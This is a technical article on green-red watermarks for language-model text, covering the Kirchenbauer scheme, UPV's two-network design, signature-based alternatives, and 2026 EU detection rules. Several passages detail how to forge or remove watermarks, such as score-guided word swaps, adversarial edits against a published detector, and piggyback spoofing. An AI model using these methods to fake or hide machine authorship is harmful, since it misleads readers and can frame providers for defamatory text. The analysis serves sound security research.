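# Publicly verifiable and unforgeable green-red watermarks for language models

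## Why checking a green-red watermark normally gives the power to forge it

A green-red watermark is a statistical pattern that a company adds to its language model's text so that a program can later recognise the text as machine-made. Before the model chooses each word, the company's software sorts the possible next words into a green group and a red group, and makes the green words somewhat more likely. The sorting changes from word to word, so readers don't notice the pattern. A program that can repeat the sorting counts the green words and finds more than chance would produce. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the scheme, which some later papers call KGW or Maryland.

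The green-red sorting depends on a secret key. The program that checks a text needs the same key as the program that marks it, and anyone who has the key can also write text that carries the mark. If a provider releases the key so that the public can check texts, anyone can therefore forge the watermark. Researchers have tried to design watermarks that only the provider can produce but that are publicly verifiable, meaning that anyone can check them, either by running the detector or by checking a proof of its result. UPV, a scheme from 2024, uses one neural network to mark text and another to check it. Other proposals rely on digital signatures, zero-knowledge proofs or a key in two parts.

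### How the scheme marks text and finds the mark

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary typically holds 50,000 tokens or more. Given the text so far, the model computes a number called a logit for each token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, giving a token with logit l a probability proportional to exp(l). The software then samples the next token, which means it draws one at random according to these probabilities. It adds that token to the text and starts again.

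Kirchenbauer and colleagues watermark text by changing the logits before sampling each token. A hash of the key and the preceding token seeds a random number generator, which puts a fraction γ of the vocabulary on a green list and leaves the rest red. The software adds a fixed bonus δ to the logit of every green token, then applies softmax and samples. The same key and preceding token always give the same green list, so a detector can rebuild it from only the key and the text.

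A token's colour depends on a window of w tokens, made up of the token itself and those just before it. With one preceding token, w is 2. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), a follow-up paper, describes the scheme with h preceding tokens, so w is h + 1.

The bonus has more effect when the model has more choice. If δ = 2 and two candidates are equally likely, one green and one red, the bonus multiplies the green token's weight by e², about 7.4, and raises its probability from 50% to 88%. After "Barack", however, the model gives "Obama" a probability of 99%. Even if "Obama" is red and every other token is green, its probability only falls to about 93%. A cruder version in the same paper banned red tokens outright, which could make "Obama" impossible. The bonus avoids this, but it leaves only a faint watermark in text with little freedom of wording, such as code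 or a passage the model has memorised.

The detector needs the key and the text. It does not need the model. It works out the green list at each position, counts the green tokens, and computes a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance predicts:

z = (green count − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, γ is 0.5, and 140 of the tokens are green. An unmarked text would have 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. So z is 40 / 7.07, or about 5.7, and roughly one in a hundred million unmarked texts would score that high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z is above 4, which should wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. At this length and γ, a text needs at least 129 green tokens to be flagged.

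One test used about 500 texts of 200 tokens each from OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. The misses were mostly texts with little freedom of wording. One near-copy of a human article scored −1.13, meaning it had slightly fewer green tokens than expected by chance.

### What a key holder can do

In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' z-test, the null hypothesis is that whoever produced the text did not know the red list rule. A high score is therefore evidence that the writer knew the rule, but it is evidence that the provider's model wrote the text only as long as nobody else knows the rule.

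Suppose someone with the key wants to publish a 200-token accusation against a politician and pass it off as the model's work. The forger first writes the accusation normally, and about 100 of its tokens will be green by chance. To reach 140, the forger has to replace about 40 red tokens with green ones. The forger looks up the colour of each token and, where it is red, tries a synonym or rephrasing. Half of the vocabulary is green at any position, so a suitable green word is often available. The forger works from left to right because changing a token also changes the green list for the next one.

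An easier way to forge the accusation is to prompt any freely available language model to write it and add δ to the green logits using the provider's key. Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed the detector to work without access to the model, so checking takes little compute, but the result does not show which model applied the bonus. The forged accusation scores 5.7, as a genuine text would.

This kind of blame is one of the main worries about forgery. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, give the example of an attacker who inserts a name into a defamatory sentence so that the provider appears responsible for it. They also mention fabricated evidence of compliance. A provider whose model did write something defamatory could also point to the published key and say that anyone might have forged the watermark.

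### Forgery, removal and what a detector gives away

Forgery, also called spoofing, means getting the detector to flag text that the watermarked model did not write. Removal, also called scrubbing, means changing watermarked text until the detector no longer flags it. The key helps with removal too, because it shows which replacement words are red, but an attacker can remove much of the watermark without the key by asking another model to paraphrase the text.

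An attacker may also have no key but be able to query a detector. How much that helps depends on what the detector returns. With verdict access, the attacker gets a yes or a no. Score access gives one number for the whole text, such as a z-score or a p-value (the probability of a result at least that extreme by chance). Token-level access gives a number for each token, which in a green-red scheme amounts to the token's colour.

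Milis and colleagues measured the difference on a green-red watermark with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, setting the detector to flag one unmarked text in 1,000. For forgery they started from human answers to questions on Reddit, about 220 tokens long on average, and either had a small model rewrite them with a tilt towards high-scoring tokens or swapped up to 10% of the words. For removal they started from marked text and pushed the other way. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

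| What the attacker gets from the detector | Forgery by rewriting | Forgery by word swaps | Removal by rewriting | Removal by word swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4% | 0.1% | 90.1% | 8.6% |
| Verdict | 1.1% | 0.5% | 96.1% | 10.7% |
| Token-level scores | 78.6% | 1.3% | 100.0% | 15.9% |

Paraphrasing removes the watermark nine times in ten even without access to a detector, so preventing removal is a weak reason to keep the detector private. Preventing forgery is a stronger reason, because forgery rarely works unless the attacker can see which tokens are green and which are red, and usually works once they can.

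The low figures for forgery by word swaps are probably due largely to the small number of swaps allowed. With γ = 0.25, a 220-token text has about 55 green tokens by chance and needs about 75 to pass. Changing 10% of the words allows about 22 swaps, so nearly every swap would have to add a green token, and each one also reshuffles the colours of the tokens after it. In the test behind the verdict figures, the attacker only produced new versions until one happened to pass, and a more patient method might do better.

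Milis and colleagues found that score access behaves like token-level access, because an attacker can estimate a token's score from the change it makes to the total. In the example above, suppose the attacker adds one token to the end of the 200-token text with 140 greens. The z-score rises from 5.66 to 5.71 if the new token is green and falls to 5.57 if it is red, so one query reveals the token's colour.

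Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that learning every green list through such queries would require submitting a number of tokens equal to the vocabulary size to the power 1 + h, where h is the number of preceding tokens used to choose each list. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 2.5 billion with one preceding token and 125 trillion with two. Learning the lists in this way is called rule recovery. Using more preceding tokens makes it harder, but also makes the watermark more fragile, because changing one token then disturbs the colours of more tokens after it. They suggest using only two or three preceding tokens in the basic scheme. A forger who wants to plant a single message needs only the colours along that message, not the full set of lists.

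### The provider's choice

Kirchenbauer and colleagues described two ways to run the watermark. In the public mode, third parties such as social media platforms run the detector. In the private mode, the provider keeps the key secret, checks text submitted through an API, and watches for users who submit many slight variations of one text.

The public mode gives every reader what they need to forge the watermark, while the private mode leaves outsiders having to trust the provider. The law firm ArentFox Schiff warns clients in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* that only the holder of the secret key can run the test, and that nobody can confirm the result independently. This is awkward when the answer matters most. For example, if people blame a model for a defamatory text, only the company that a positive result would hurt can run the test.

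Outsiders also have to send the provider the text they want checked. A teacher with a student's essay, or an editor with an unpublished manuscript, must show it to an AI company to learn whether that company's model wrote it. If there are several providers, each with its own key, they must show it to each one.

### Who may check text in late 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that machines can detect. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how its signatories can comply. They watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens and provide a detector, generally free of charge and open to the public wherever the public may come across the content. Because text watermarks are less reliable, a signatory may temporarily restrict the detector for them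 to verified experts, including regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. Signatories must delete submitted text straight after the check and supply a digitally signed result on request. The signature shows that the provider gave a certain answer about a certain text, but people must still trust the provider that the answer was right.

Anthropic, a signatory, marks the text of its Claude models with a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which is not a green-red scheme. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the method changes only the source of the randomness used to choose words and adds no bonus to favoured ones. Detection still needs the key used to choose the words, so the shared-key problem remains. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the detector is in private preview for eligible organisations of the kinds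 the Code lists, and for selected businesses that must check their own Claude output. OpenAI announced its mark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported that researchers and expert organisations can apply for access case by case, and that the detector returns only a verdict. OpenAI says it keeps the detector off the public web because it misses marks and gives false positives, whereas Milis and colleagues name tampering as the standard reason for secrecy.

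Google offers the public even less for text. When it launched its checking portal in 2025, Google's *SynthID Detector* listed text among the things users could upload. By the second half of 2026 the portal took only images, video and audio, which Google confirmed in the developer forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*. Text from the Gemini API does carry the mark, but no public tool can check it. Google has released an open-source SynthID-Text detector, but it works only for people who run their own model with their own keys. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, reported on 2 December that Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher who proposed an early text watermark in 2022, was glad that the EU had passed its law but disappointed that the public still had no effective detection tools.

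## How UPV marks text with one network and checks it with another

UPV, introduced by Liu, Pan and colleagues (2023) in *An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models*, keeps the green and red tokens of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' scheme but replaces the shared key with two small neural networks. A neural network is a function with many numbers, called parameters, that a computer tunes on examples. The provider uses a secret marking network to colour tokens while the language model writes. It publishes a checking network, which outputs one label for a whole text, watermarked or not. Liu and colleagues call the scheme unforgeable because they expect the marking network to be hard to work out from the checking network.

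### Marking the text

At each step the software colours only the K tokens with the highest logits. Liu and colleagues mostly used top-K sampling with K = 20, which never picks a token outside the top 20, so the other tokens don't need colours. For each of these candidates, the software puts the preceding w − 1 tokens in front of it and feeds this window to the marking network, which outputs 1 for green or 0 for red. The software then adds δ to the logits of the green candidates and samples as usual.

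Suppose w is 5, each word is one token, and the text so far ends in "the committee voted to". If the candidates include "approve" and "delay", the marking network receives "the committee voted to approve" and "the committee voted to delay". It may label the first green and the second red.

The marking network takes each token as a binary number. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so 16 binary digits are enough. Five layers turn the 16 digits into a list of 64 numbers, called the token's embedding. With w = 5, the five embeddings joined end to end make 320 numbers, which a three-layer classifier reduces to a single label. Together, these layers have about 42,500 parameters, close to the 43,000 that Liu and colleagues report and far fewer than GPT-2's 124 million.

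The original scheme fixes the green share at exactly γ, but the marking network colours one candidate at a time, which doesn't guarantee that share. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the network on 5,000 random examples, exactly half of them green. Any tokens can be green, as long as outsiders don't know which ones are and the share stays near γ. By the end of training the share was close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of at most 0.02.

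Marking added about 1 millisecond to the 30 that GPT-2 needed for each token. When Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared UPV with their own scheme in *VOW*, generation with UPV took 361 milliseconds per token, against 25 without a watermark. Their implementation colours the whole vocabulary at every step, but that may not be the only reason for the slowdown, because Liu and colleagues needed only twice as long for 20,000 candidates as for 20.

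### The adjusted z-score

The marking network's colours allow an ordinary z-test, but the green share is now slightly uncertain. Liu and colleagues add a term for this, where σ is the standard deviation of the share:

z = (green count − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ) + σ²T)

With 200 tokens, γ = 0.5 and σ = 0.02, the new term adds 0.08 to a variance of 50, which makes no practical difference.

The formula assumes that the deviations at different positions are independent and so mostly cancel out, but they might not. If the share were 52% throughout one text and 48% throughout another, the deviations would add up, and the extra term would be σ²T² = 16. The standard deviation of the green count would rise from 7.1 to 8.1, and a text with 140 green tokens would score 4.9 instead of 5.7.

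The deviations do seem to add up in real text. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, human texts had an average z-score of about −1, or roughly 93 green tokens in 200 instead of the 100 expected by chance. Luan and colleagues found a larger problem in the other direction when they used a marking network to count green tokens in a million unmarked web texts. Of these, 7,920 had z-scores of 4 or more, compared with about 32 expected by chance. A likely reason is that ordinary text repeats a few common phrases, so the colours of those phrases can skew the whole count. The marking network learned to balance colours on random examples, which does not prevent this.

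### Training the checking network

The public could run the z-test only if the provider published the marking network. The checking network is meant to give the same answer without revealing any colours. It is an LSTM, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a running summary forward. After the last token it outputs a number between 0 and 1, and text that scores above 0.5 counts as watermarked. Liu and colleagues say in one place that the network has two layers and in another that it has five.

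Liu and colleagues trained the checking network on 10,000 lists of random token IDs, half of them watermarked, with labels from the adjusted z-test. In principle, the lists don't need to make sense, because a token's colour depends only on the IDs in its window, so any list has a z-score. Random lists also don't tie the network to one subject or style. It did almost as well as a direct count on encyclopedia texts about agents, places and species.

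Still, 10,000 lists are a tiny fraction of the about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible lists of 200 GPT-2 tokens, so the checking network has to generalise far beyond them. Ordinary text also looks quite different from random IDs.

The first tokens of a text have too few tokens before them to fill a window, so Liu and colleagues treat the text as a loop. The first token's window then includes the last few tokens of the text. This is a precaution against attackers who repeatedly change the final token to see how the output changes.

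The checking network would be hard to train from scratch, because it would have to learn both the colouring rule and how to count from a single yes or no for each training list. Liu and colleagues made the task easier by copying the marking network's five embedding layers, which already carry information about how tokens affect colour, into the checking network. They froze the copies so that further training could not change them.

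Without the shared embedding layers, the checking network's F1 fell by 72 points on average, to about 26. F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that falls with both missed watermarks and false alarms. In one test the network missed every watermarked text, and in another it flagged 42% of the human-written texts. When the network started with copies of the layers but training could adjust them, F1 fell by 11 points, mostly because the network missed more watermarks. It may have fitted the 10,000 training lists too closely.

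Because the two networks share an embedding, the provider publishes part of its secret. The embedding's five layers hold about 17,700 of the marking network's 42,500 parameters, and only the three-layer classifier stays private.

### Detection accuracy

Liu and colleagues tested UPV on GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B. They gave each model the first 30 words of texts from two collections, C4 (web pages) and DBpedia (encyclopedia entries), and had it write about 200 more tokens. Each test used 500 generated texts and 500 human-written ones, with w = 5, γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. For comparison, they also used what they call key-based detection, which computes the z-score directly from the marking network's colours.

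Besides top-K sampling they used beam search, which develops several versions of a text in parallel and keeps the most probable. These are the error rates on C4:

| Model and method of choosing tokens | Human texts flagged: marking network's count | Human texts flagged: checking network | Marked texts missed: marking network's count | Marked texts missed: checking network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, top-K | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
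| GPT-2, beam search | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| OPT-1.3B, top-K | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 4.7% |
| OPT-1.3B, beam search | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| LLaMA-7B, top-K | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| LLaMA-7B, beam search | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Across both collections, F1 ranged from 97.5 to 99.8 for the public checking network and from 98.5 to 100 for the direct count. The network is therefore nearly as accurate as the direct count on unedited text of this length.

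The false-positive rates are harder to trust. Even if the detector flagged none of 500 human texts, we could only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 0.6%. A university that checks 10,000 human-written essays could therefore wrongly accuse up to about 60 students.

Liu and colleagues also used oddly low z-score thresholds of 1 for GPT-2 and OPT-1.3B and 3 for LLaMA-7B, whereas Kirchenbauer and colleagues used 4. At a threshold of 1, chance alone should flag about 16% of unmarked texts, yet the direct count flagged at most 0.2%, so well under half of the tokens in the human texts must have been green. This lowered the false-positive rate by luck. If a provider trained a new marking network, more than half of the tokens in human texts might be green, which would raise the rate.

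Most of the test texts were also easy to classify. For LLaMA-7B on C4, human texts had z-scores around −1 and marked texts around 9, both far from the threshold of 3. F1 was close to 100 in those ranges but dropped sharply near the threshold. A short text, or one that a student has partly rewritten, is more likely to score near the threshold.

The original detector can give a p-value, so its user can choose the false-alarm rate. The checking network gives only a score with no known false-alarm rate attached. A user could raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, but would have to test many human texts to learn how much that reduces false alarms. Luan and colleagues ran such a test at the default setting, and the network flagged 1,748 of a million unmarked C4 texts, or 0.17%. That rate is good for a rough screening tool, but a flag is still poor evidence against an individual student.

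### Rewritten text

Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, to rewrite the texts. The checking network's F1 fell by 6.7 points on average, to between 89.2 and 96.4, but stayed 1.5 points above the direct count's.

But the checking network now flagged between 4.6% and 18% of unmarked human texts, up from less than 2%. Rewriting the marked texts cannot change how often a fixed detector flags the human ones, so either the detector was set to flag text more readily for this test or GPT-3.5 rewrote the human texts too. Even with a high F1, an 18% false-positive rate would make the detector useless in a school.

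They ran this test only with windows of 1 and 2, not with the window of 5 from the main tests. A wider window makes the watermark more fragile. If a rewrite leaves each token in place with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, then 80% of windows survive when w is 1 and 64% when w is 2, but only 33% when w is 5. UPV's protection against forgery relies on a wide window, so a provider can't count on both that protection and the robustness measured in this test.

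### Later tests

These results date from 2023 and early 2024, and later tests disagree about how well UPV works. *MarkLLM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a toolkit for comparing watermarks that shares several authors with UPV, reported the most favourable results. On 200 marked and 200 unmarked texts, again with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the checking network detected every marked text and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. F1 fell to 82.7 after paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 and to 86.4 after paraphrasing by Dipper, a model built for that purpose. For Kirchenbauer and colleagues' scheme, it fell further, to 80.3 and 78.5.

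In *Watermark under Fire*, an independent evaluation, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) got much worse results for UPV. They used Qwen2.5-14B, a newer and larger model, to write the conclusions of academic papers, and set each detector to flag 1% of unmarked texts. UPV caught only 40% of the unaltered marked texts. The original green-red scheme caught 99.3% in the same test, so the model and the type of text can't fully explain UPV's low detection rate.

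One possible cause is how they set the detector. A checking network trained on yes-or-no answers may give most texts a score close to 0 or 1. If slightly more than 1% of human texts score close to 1, a detector allowed to flag only 1% of human texts must also miss many marked ones. Liang and colleagues did find UPV more prone to false positives than the original scheme.

They also found UPV's detection erratic. In one series of tests, it caught 30% of marked texts after Dipper reworded 20% of each, 6% after 40%, and 65% after 60%, although heavier rewriting should make a watermark harder to find. They repeated the experiments and attributed this to the instability of the checking network.

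The effect on writing quality is just as unclear. Researchers often measure it by perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model. Pan and colleagues measured 10.6 for UPV, against 8.2 without a watermark and 13.6 for the original scheme. Luan and colleagues, using a Qwen model, measured 25.5 for UPV against 5.1 without a watermark, a severe loss of fluency. Yet UPV did little damage in their tests of practical skills. The model solved 79% of a set of maths word problems with UPV, against 81% without a watermark, and 50% of a set of programming tasks, against 55%.

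Luan and colleagues also tested paraphrasing with GPT-3.5 and the much newer GPT-5.6. None of the watermarks they compared remained reliably detectable, so this weakness is not specific to UPV. UPV's checking network took 8 milliseconds to check a 500-token text, less than any other detector they timed.

### Whether the two networks agree

Luan and colleagues object that the checking network is not guaranteed to agree with the marking network. A shared key rules out such disagreement, but UPV's checking network is only trained to approximate the green count, and nobody has proved a limit on its error rate.

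They compared the two tests on the million unmarked texts. Of the 7,920 that scored 4 or more by the marking network's count, the checking network flagged only 1,437, and it flagged another 311 that the count did not. The two disagreed on 6,794 texts, or 0.7%. Luan and colleagues point out that this is not an error rate, because the two tests had not been tuned to the same strictness. The public detector gave fewer false positives on these texts. But in a dispute over a defamatory text, the provider could count green tokens privately and announce one result while a journalist runs the public detector and gets the opposite result.

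A dishonest provider could also publish a checking network that does not match its marking network, for example one that fails to detect most of the text the provider's model writes. Luan and colleagues argue that running the published network shows only what that network outputs, since no cryptographic commitment ties it to the marking. Outsiders can partly check for this by having the provider's model write a few hundred texts and counting how many the checking network detects. That would expose a checking network that fails often, but it could not show whether its answer about one disputed text is right.

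## Whether UPV's public detector can be used to forge

The provider of a UPV watermark publishes the checking network, so a forger can run it on any number of texts without the provider noticing. Liu and colleagues accept this and assume an attacker can make unlimited queries. They argue that such an attacker still can't work out how the secret marking network colours tokens, and they ran two tests to support this. But a forger may be able to get a single text past the checking network without knowing the colours.

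### Why one verdict does not reveal the colours

Someone who has the marking network can colour every token in a text, count the green ones and decide whether the text is watermarked. Working out the colours from the detector's verdict is harder, because the verdict on a 200-token text depends on 200 colours and a "yes" shows only that enough of them are green. Even an attacker who knew 199 of the colours could work out the last one only if it decided the verdict.

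Liu and colleagues call this computational asymmetry and compare it to asymmetric cryptography, in which anyone can check a digital signature but only the owner of a secret key can produce one. The comparison makes UPV seem more secure than has been shown. Cryptographers trust signatures because forging one would mean solving a mathematical problem that many people have tried to solve for decades. UPV relies on the difficulty of training one small network from another's answers, and nobody has proved that this is hard.

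Each verdict gives the attacker at most one bit of information, but the attacker can collect millions of them. The attacker also doesn't have to learn each window's colour separately. Because the provider publishes the shared embedding, the attacker needs only the marking network's other 24,800 or so parameters to colour every window. The original scheme uses a hash to choose each green list, so knowing some lists doesn't help to predict others. A small neural network doesn't guarantee this, and it may well give similar windows the same colour.

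### Training a copy of the marking network

In their first test, Liu and colleagues, acting as the attacker, tried to train a copy of the marking network. They generated 10,000 random lists of 100 to 200 tokens and had the checking network label each one. The copy coloured the tokens in each list, and training raised its share of green tokens if the label was "watermarked" and lowered it otherwise. The copy started with the checking network's embedding layers, so the test accounted for what the provider releases.

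The copy's F1 fell as the window grew, until it reached 50 out of 100, which is no better than guessing. Beyond a certain point, adding more lists hardly helped.

A determined forger could probably do better. If the lists were uniformly random, about 16% of them would count as watermarked at the z-score threshold of 1 that Liu and colleagues used for GPT-2, but only about 13 of the 10,000 would at the threshold of 3 that they used for LLaMA-7B. A forger could instead collect thousands of watermarked texts just by using the provider's model.

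The training target was also crude. At a threshold of 3, a list of 150 tokens counts as watermarked if at least 94 are green, yet the training rewarded the copy for colouring all 150 green. A target that accounted for the threshold would be better. The test shows that one simple attack fails at wide windows, which is much weaker evidence than showing that the rule is hard to recover.

Liu and colleagues also generated text with rules of varying quality and concluded that a recovered rule needs an F1 above 90 for forgery. But their forger used the same bonus as the provider, δ = 2, and a real forger can use a larger one. If a rule gets 65% of colours right and the forger picks only tokens that the rule labels green, about 130 of 200 tokens will actually be green, which gives a z-score of 4.2. This exceeds every threshold that Liu and colleagues used, although the text may read worse because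 the forger gives up half of the vocabulary at each step. A window at which the copy reached an F1 of 65 or 70 would therefore not be safe.

### Learning the colours from marked text

The second test used token frequencies to infer which tokens are green, without using the detector. If a token follows a certain phrase more often in watermarked text than in ordinary text, it is probably green after that phrase. Sadasivan and colleagues used this method against the original scheme in 2023. Liu and colleagues applied it to the 181 most common phrases of w − 1 tokens and found that it works only when the window is small.

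The attack is harder with larger w because longer phrases are rarer. With w = 2, the attacker compares the words that follow a single token, and the most common token, "the", makes up 4% of the text. With w = 5, the attacker compares the words that follow a four-token phrase. The most common such phrase, a comma and closing quotation mark followed by "he said", has a frequency of 0.008%. A million tokens of text contain "the" about 40,000 times but that phrase only about 80 times, too few to compare the many words that could follow it.

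Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) nevertheless classed UPV as forgeable in *Bileve*. They argued that an attacker can train another model on a green-red model's output, and that the new model will then write watermarked text by itself. They expected this to work on UPV because it is a green-red scheme, but did not try it.

Forgery attacks on other watermarks have had mixed results. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested a newer method of learning the colours on the original green-red scheme. With 2.2 million tokens of marked text, 91% of the forgeries passed as watermarked. Pang, Hu and colleagues add that the method's inventors had succeeded even when each colour depended on four preceding tokens, as it does in UPV with w = 5. Milis and colleagues attacked TextSeal, which is not a green-red watermark, and found that such attacks worked with two preceding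 tokens but succeeded at most 3% of the time with three. Because these results are for other watermarks, they don't settle how well UPV's wide window protects it.

### Probing the last token

If UPV treated the end of a text as the original scheme does, an attacker could use the last token to work out which tokens are green. A token in the middle of a text affects its own colour and those of the next w − 1 tokens, but the last token affects only its own. Liu and colleagues give an example with w = 3 and a text of six tokens, A to F. The attacker replaces F with four other tokens in turn and compares the checking network's scores. If two of the replacements score clearly higher than the other two, the higher-scoring two are green after D and E.

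Liu and colleagues try to prevent this by treating the text as a loop, which they call a cyclic document. The window for A is then E, F, A, and the window for B is F, A, B. Replacing F now changes three colours at once, or five when w = 5, and the attacker sees only their combined effect.

This makes the last token's colour harder to infer, but the attacker can still recover it by repeating the comparison with different opening tokens and averaging the results. The colours at the start of the text vary across these comparisons while the last token's colour stays the same, so the average shows its effect more clearly.

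### Recovering the rule or passing one text

Liu and colleagues call a public watermark unforgeable if "the watermark generation method" is hard to obtain even with the detector. The survey *Building Intelligence Identification System via Large Language Model Watermarking* (2024) uses the word in the same sense and credits them with the first formal assessment of unforgeability.

But an attacker can also forge without knowing the rule. Someone who wants to blame a provider for a defamatory text only needs that text to pass the detector. Another survey, *SoK* (2024), defines unforgeability to cover this case. It requires that nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce watermarked content that the model did not output word for word, and it considers this essential for using a watermark to blame a model for harmful content.

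That definition conflicts with robustness. If a detector still recognises a text after someone changes a word, it accepts a text that the model did not write. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, therefore count a text as a forgery only if the detector accepts it and it is far from every text the attacker received from the model, by some chosen measure such as the number of replaced words. Their attacker has the public detector and can request any number of texts.

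Lin and colleagues distinguish unforgeability from soundness, the property that a text written without any knowledge of the keys will almost never pass. UPV's false-positive rates on human texts concern soundness. They show how often the checking network wrongly flags text by people who aren't trying to fool it, but they are little evidence of how well it resists deliberate forgery.

An easy attack that Pang and colleagues call piggyback spoofing counts as forgery under some definitions but not others. They took genuine watermarked text and asked GPT-4 to change fewer than three words so that it became false. In one example, Alan Turing's birth year was changed from 1912 to 1950. About 94% of the altered texts still had a z-score above 4. These are forgeries under the definition in *SoK*, but not under the one from Lin and colleagues, because each is nearly a copy of real output. They don't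 break UPV's definition either, since the attacker learns nothing about the colours.

UPV probably can't stop this attack. With w = 5, changing two one-token words affects ten colours. A text with a z-score of 9, which is typical for LLaMA-7B with UPV, would still score about 8.5.

### How a score can guide a forger

Suppose a forger has written a 200-token accusation and about 100 of the tokens are green by chance. With γ = 0.5, the text needs 122 green tokens to exceed a z-score of 3. The forger doesn't know any token's colour but can replace words and run the detector again.

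With w = 5, replacing a token redraws five colours, its own and those of the next four tokens. On average, 2.5 of these tokens are green before the replacement and 2.5 after, so random replacements gain nothing on average. But if the detector returns a score that follows the green count exactly, and the forger has five acceptable words for a given place, including the original, the best word will make about 3.8 of the five tokens green on average, a gain of about 1.3. Gaining 22 green tokens takes about 18 such places and some 70 queries. This changes the text only lightly, and the forger never learns which tokens are green.

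A forger who writes the text from scratch can do something similar at every token. In a scheme without the cyclic document, 75% of the tokens will be green if the forger always has two acceptable candidates and takes the one with the higher score. The cyclic document adds noise from the four colours at the start of the text, which lowers the share to about 62%, or about 125 tokens in 200. This is still just enough to pass.

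A yes-or-no verdict helps a forger much less. A text with 100 green tokens gets a "no", and it still gets a "no" if a replacement adds or removes three green tokens. The forger can't tell which changes to keep until the text is close to the threshold.

A forger can still rewrite the whole text until UPV's checking network flags a version by chance. In the test by Luan and colleagues, the network flagged 0.17% of unmarked web texts, or about one in 570. If it flagged rewrites of the accusation at the same rate, the forger would need about 570 of them on average. Checking them at 8 milliseconds each would take less than five seconds, although writing them would take longer. Rewrites of one message share phrases, so the true number could be higher or lower.

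Besides the verdict, anyone who has UPV's checking network can read its score for the whole text and the more finely graded value from which it computes that score. This value may not follow the green count closely, especially far from the threshold, because Liu and colleagues trained the network only on yes-or-no labels. If the value is too erratic, the edits described above would take more attempts or fail.

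However, the forger only has to fool the network, not raise the green count. Small, carefully chosen changes to the input often change a neural network's output, and someone with all the parameters can calculate which changes affect it most. A text forged this way might have an ordinary number of green tokens. The provider could discover this with the marking network and deny having produced the text, but outsiders would have to trust the provider.

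### Measured attacks on similar detectors

None of the researchers who measured forgery with detector access tested UPV. The closest match is an experiment by Pang and colleagues, because their detector returned one z-score for the whole text. The attacker generated text with their own model, submitted candidate tokens to the detector and favoured those that raised the score. On an ordinary green-red watermark, 98% of the forgeries passed. The attack used an average of 2.95 queries per token, or about 590 for a 200-token text.

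Milis and colleagues got more mixed results with their green-red watermark. Forging a watermark by rewriting text rarely worked when the detector returned only a verdict, but usually worked when it returned token scores. UPV's network doesn't return token scores, so the higher success rate doesn't directly apply to it. An attacker could estimate token scores from the whole-text score, which Milis and colleagues say takes at least twice as many queries. This estimate is noisy unless the attacker adds tokens at the end of a text, and it would be noisy even then for UPV, which treats the document as cyclic. Milis and colleagues nonetheless describe UPV in their survey of earlier work as unforgeable even with a public detector.

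Word swaps rarely succeeded in their test, even with token scores. This seems to contradict the accusation example, where 18 replacements in 200 tokens were enough. However, their test had a smaller green share, and their attacker judged each new word by its own score, ignoring its effect on the colours of the following words. The score of the whole text reflects all of those colours, so UPV's output could be more useful than token scores for this kind of edit.

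Pang and colleagues also tested a defence that adds random noise to the z-score before the detector returns it. The noise is fixed by the text and a secret key, so an attacker can't average it away by submitting the same text repeatedly. Forgery fell from 98% to 0%, while the detector's accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 97.2%. They warn that an attacker could still make progress by changing several tokens at a time, though this would take many more queries.

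This defence doesn't work for a network that the forger can download, because the forger can read its output before anyone adds noise. A UPV provider could keep the checking network on its own server, return only verdicts or noisy scores, and limit the number of queries. Outsiders would then have to send it their texts and trust its answers again.

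## Other ways to let outsiders check: signatures, zero-knowledge proofs and split keys

Liu and colleagues only compared UPV to a digital signature. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) replaced the green-red lists with an actual signature embedded in the text. Other researchers keep the lists and give outsiders either a proof that the provider counted correctly or a detector for half of the watermark.

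### Writing a signature into the text

In Fairoze and colleagues' scheme, the model first writes a short opening as usual. The software hashes the opening and signs the hash with the provider's secret key, which gives 328 bits to hide in the rest of the text. It scrambles these bits so that they look random. The model then writes in short blocks, and the software hashes each block to a single bit. If that bit doesn't match the next one to hide, the model rewrites the block until it does, which takes two attempts on average. Because the hidden bits look random, choosing blocks this way should hardly change how the model writes.

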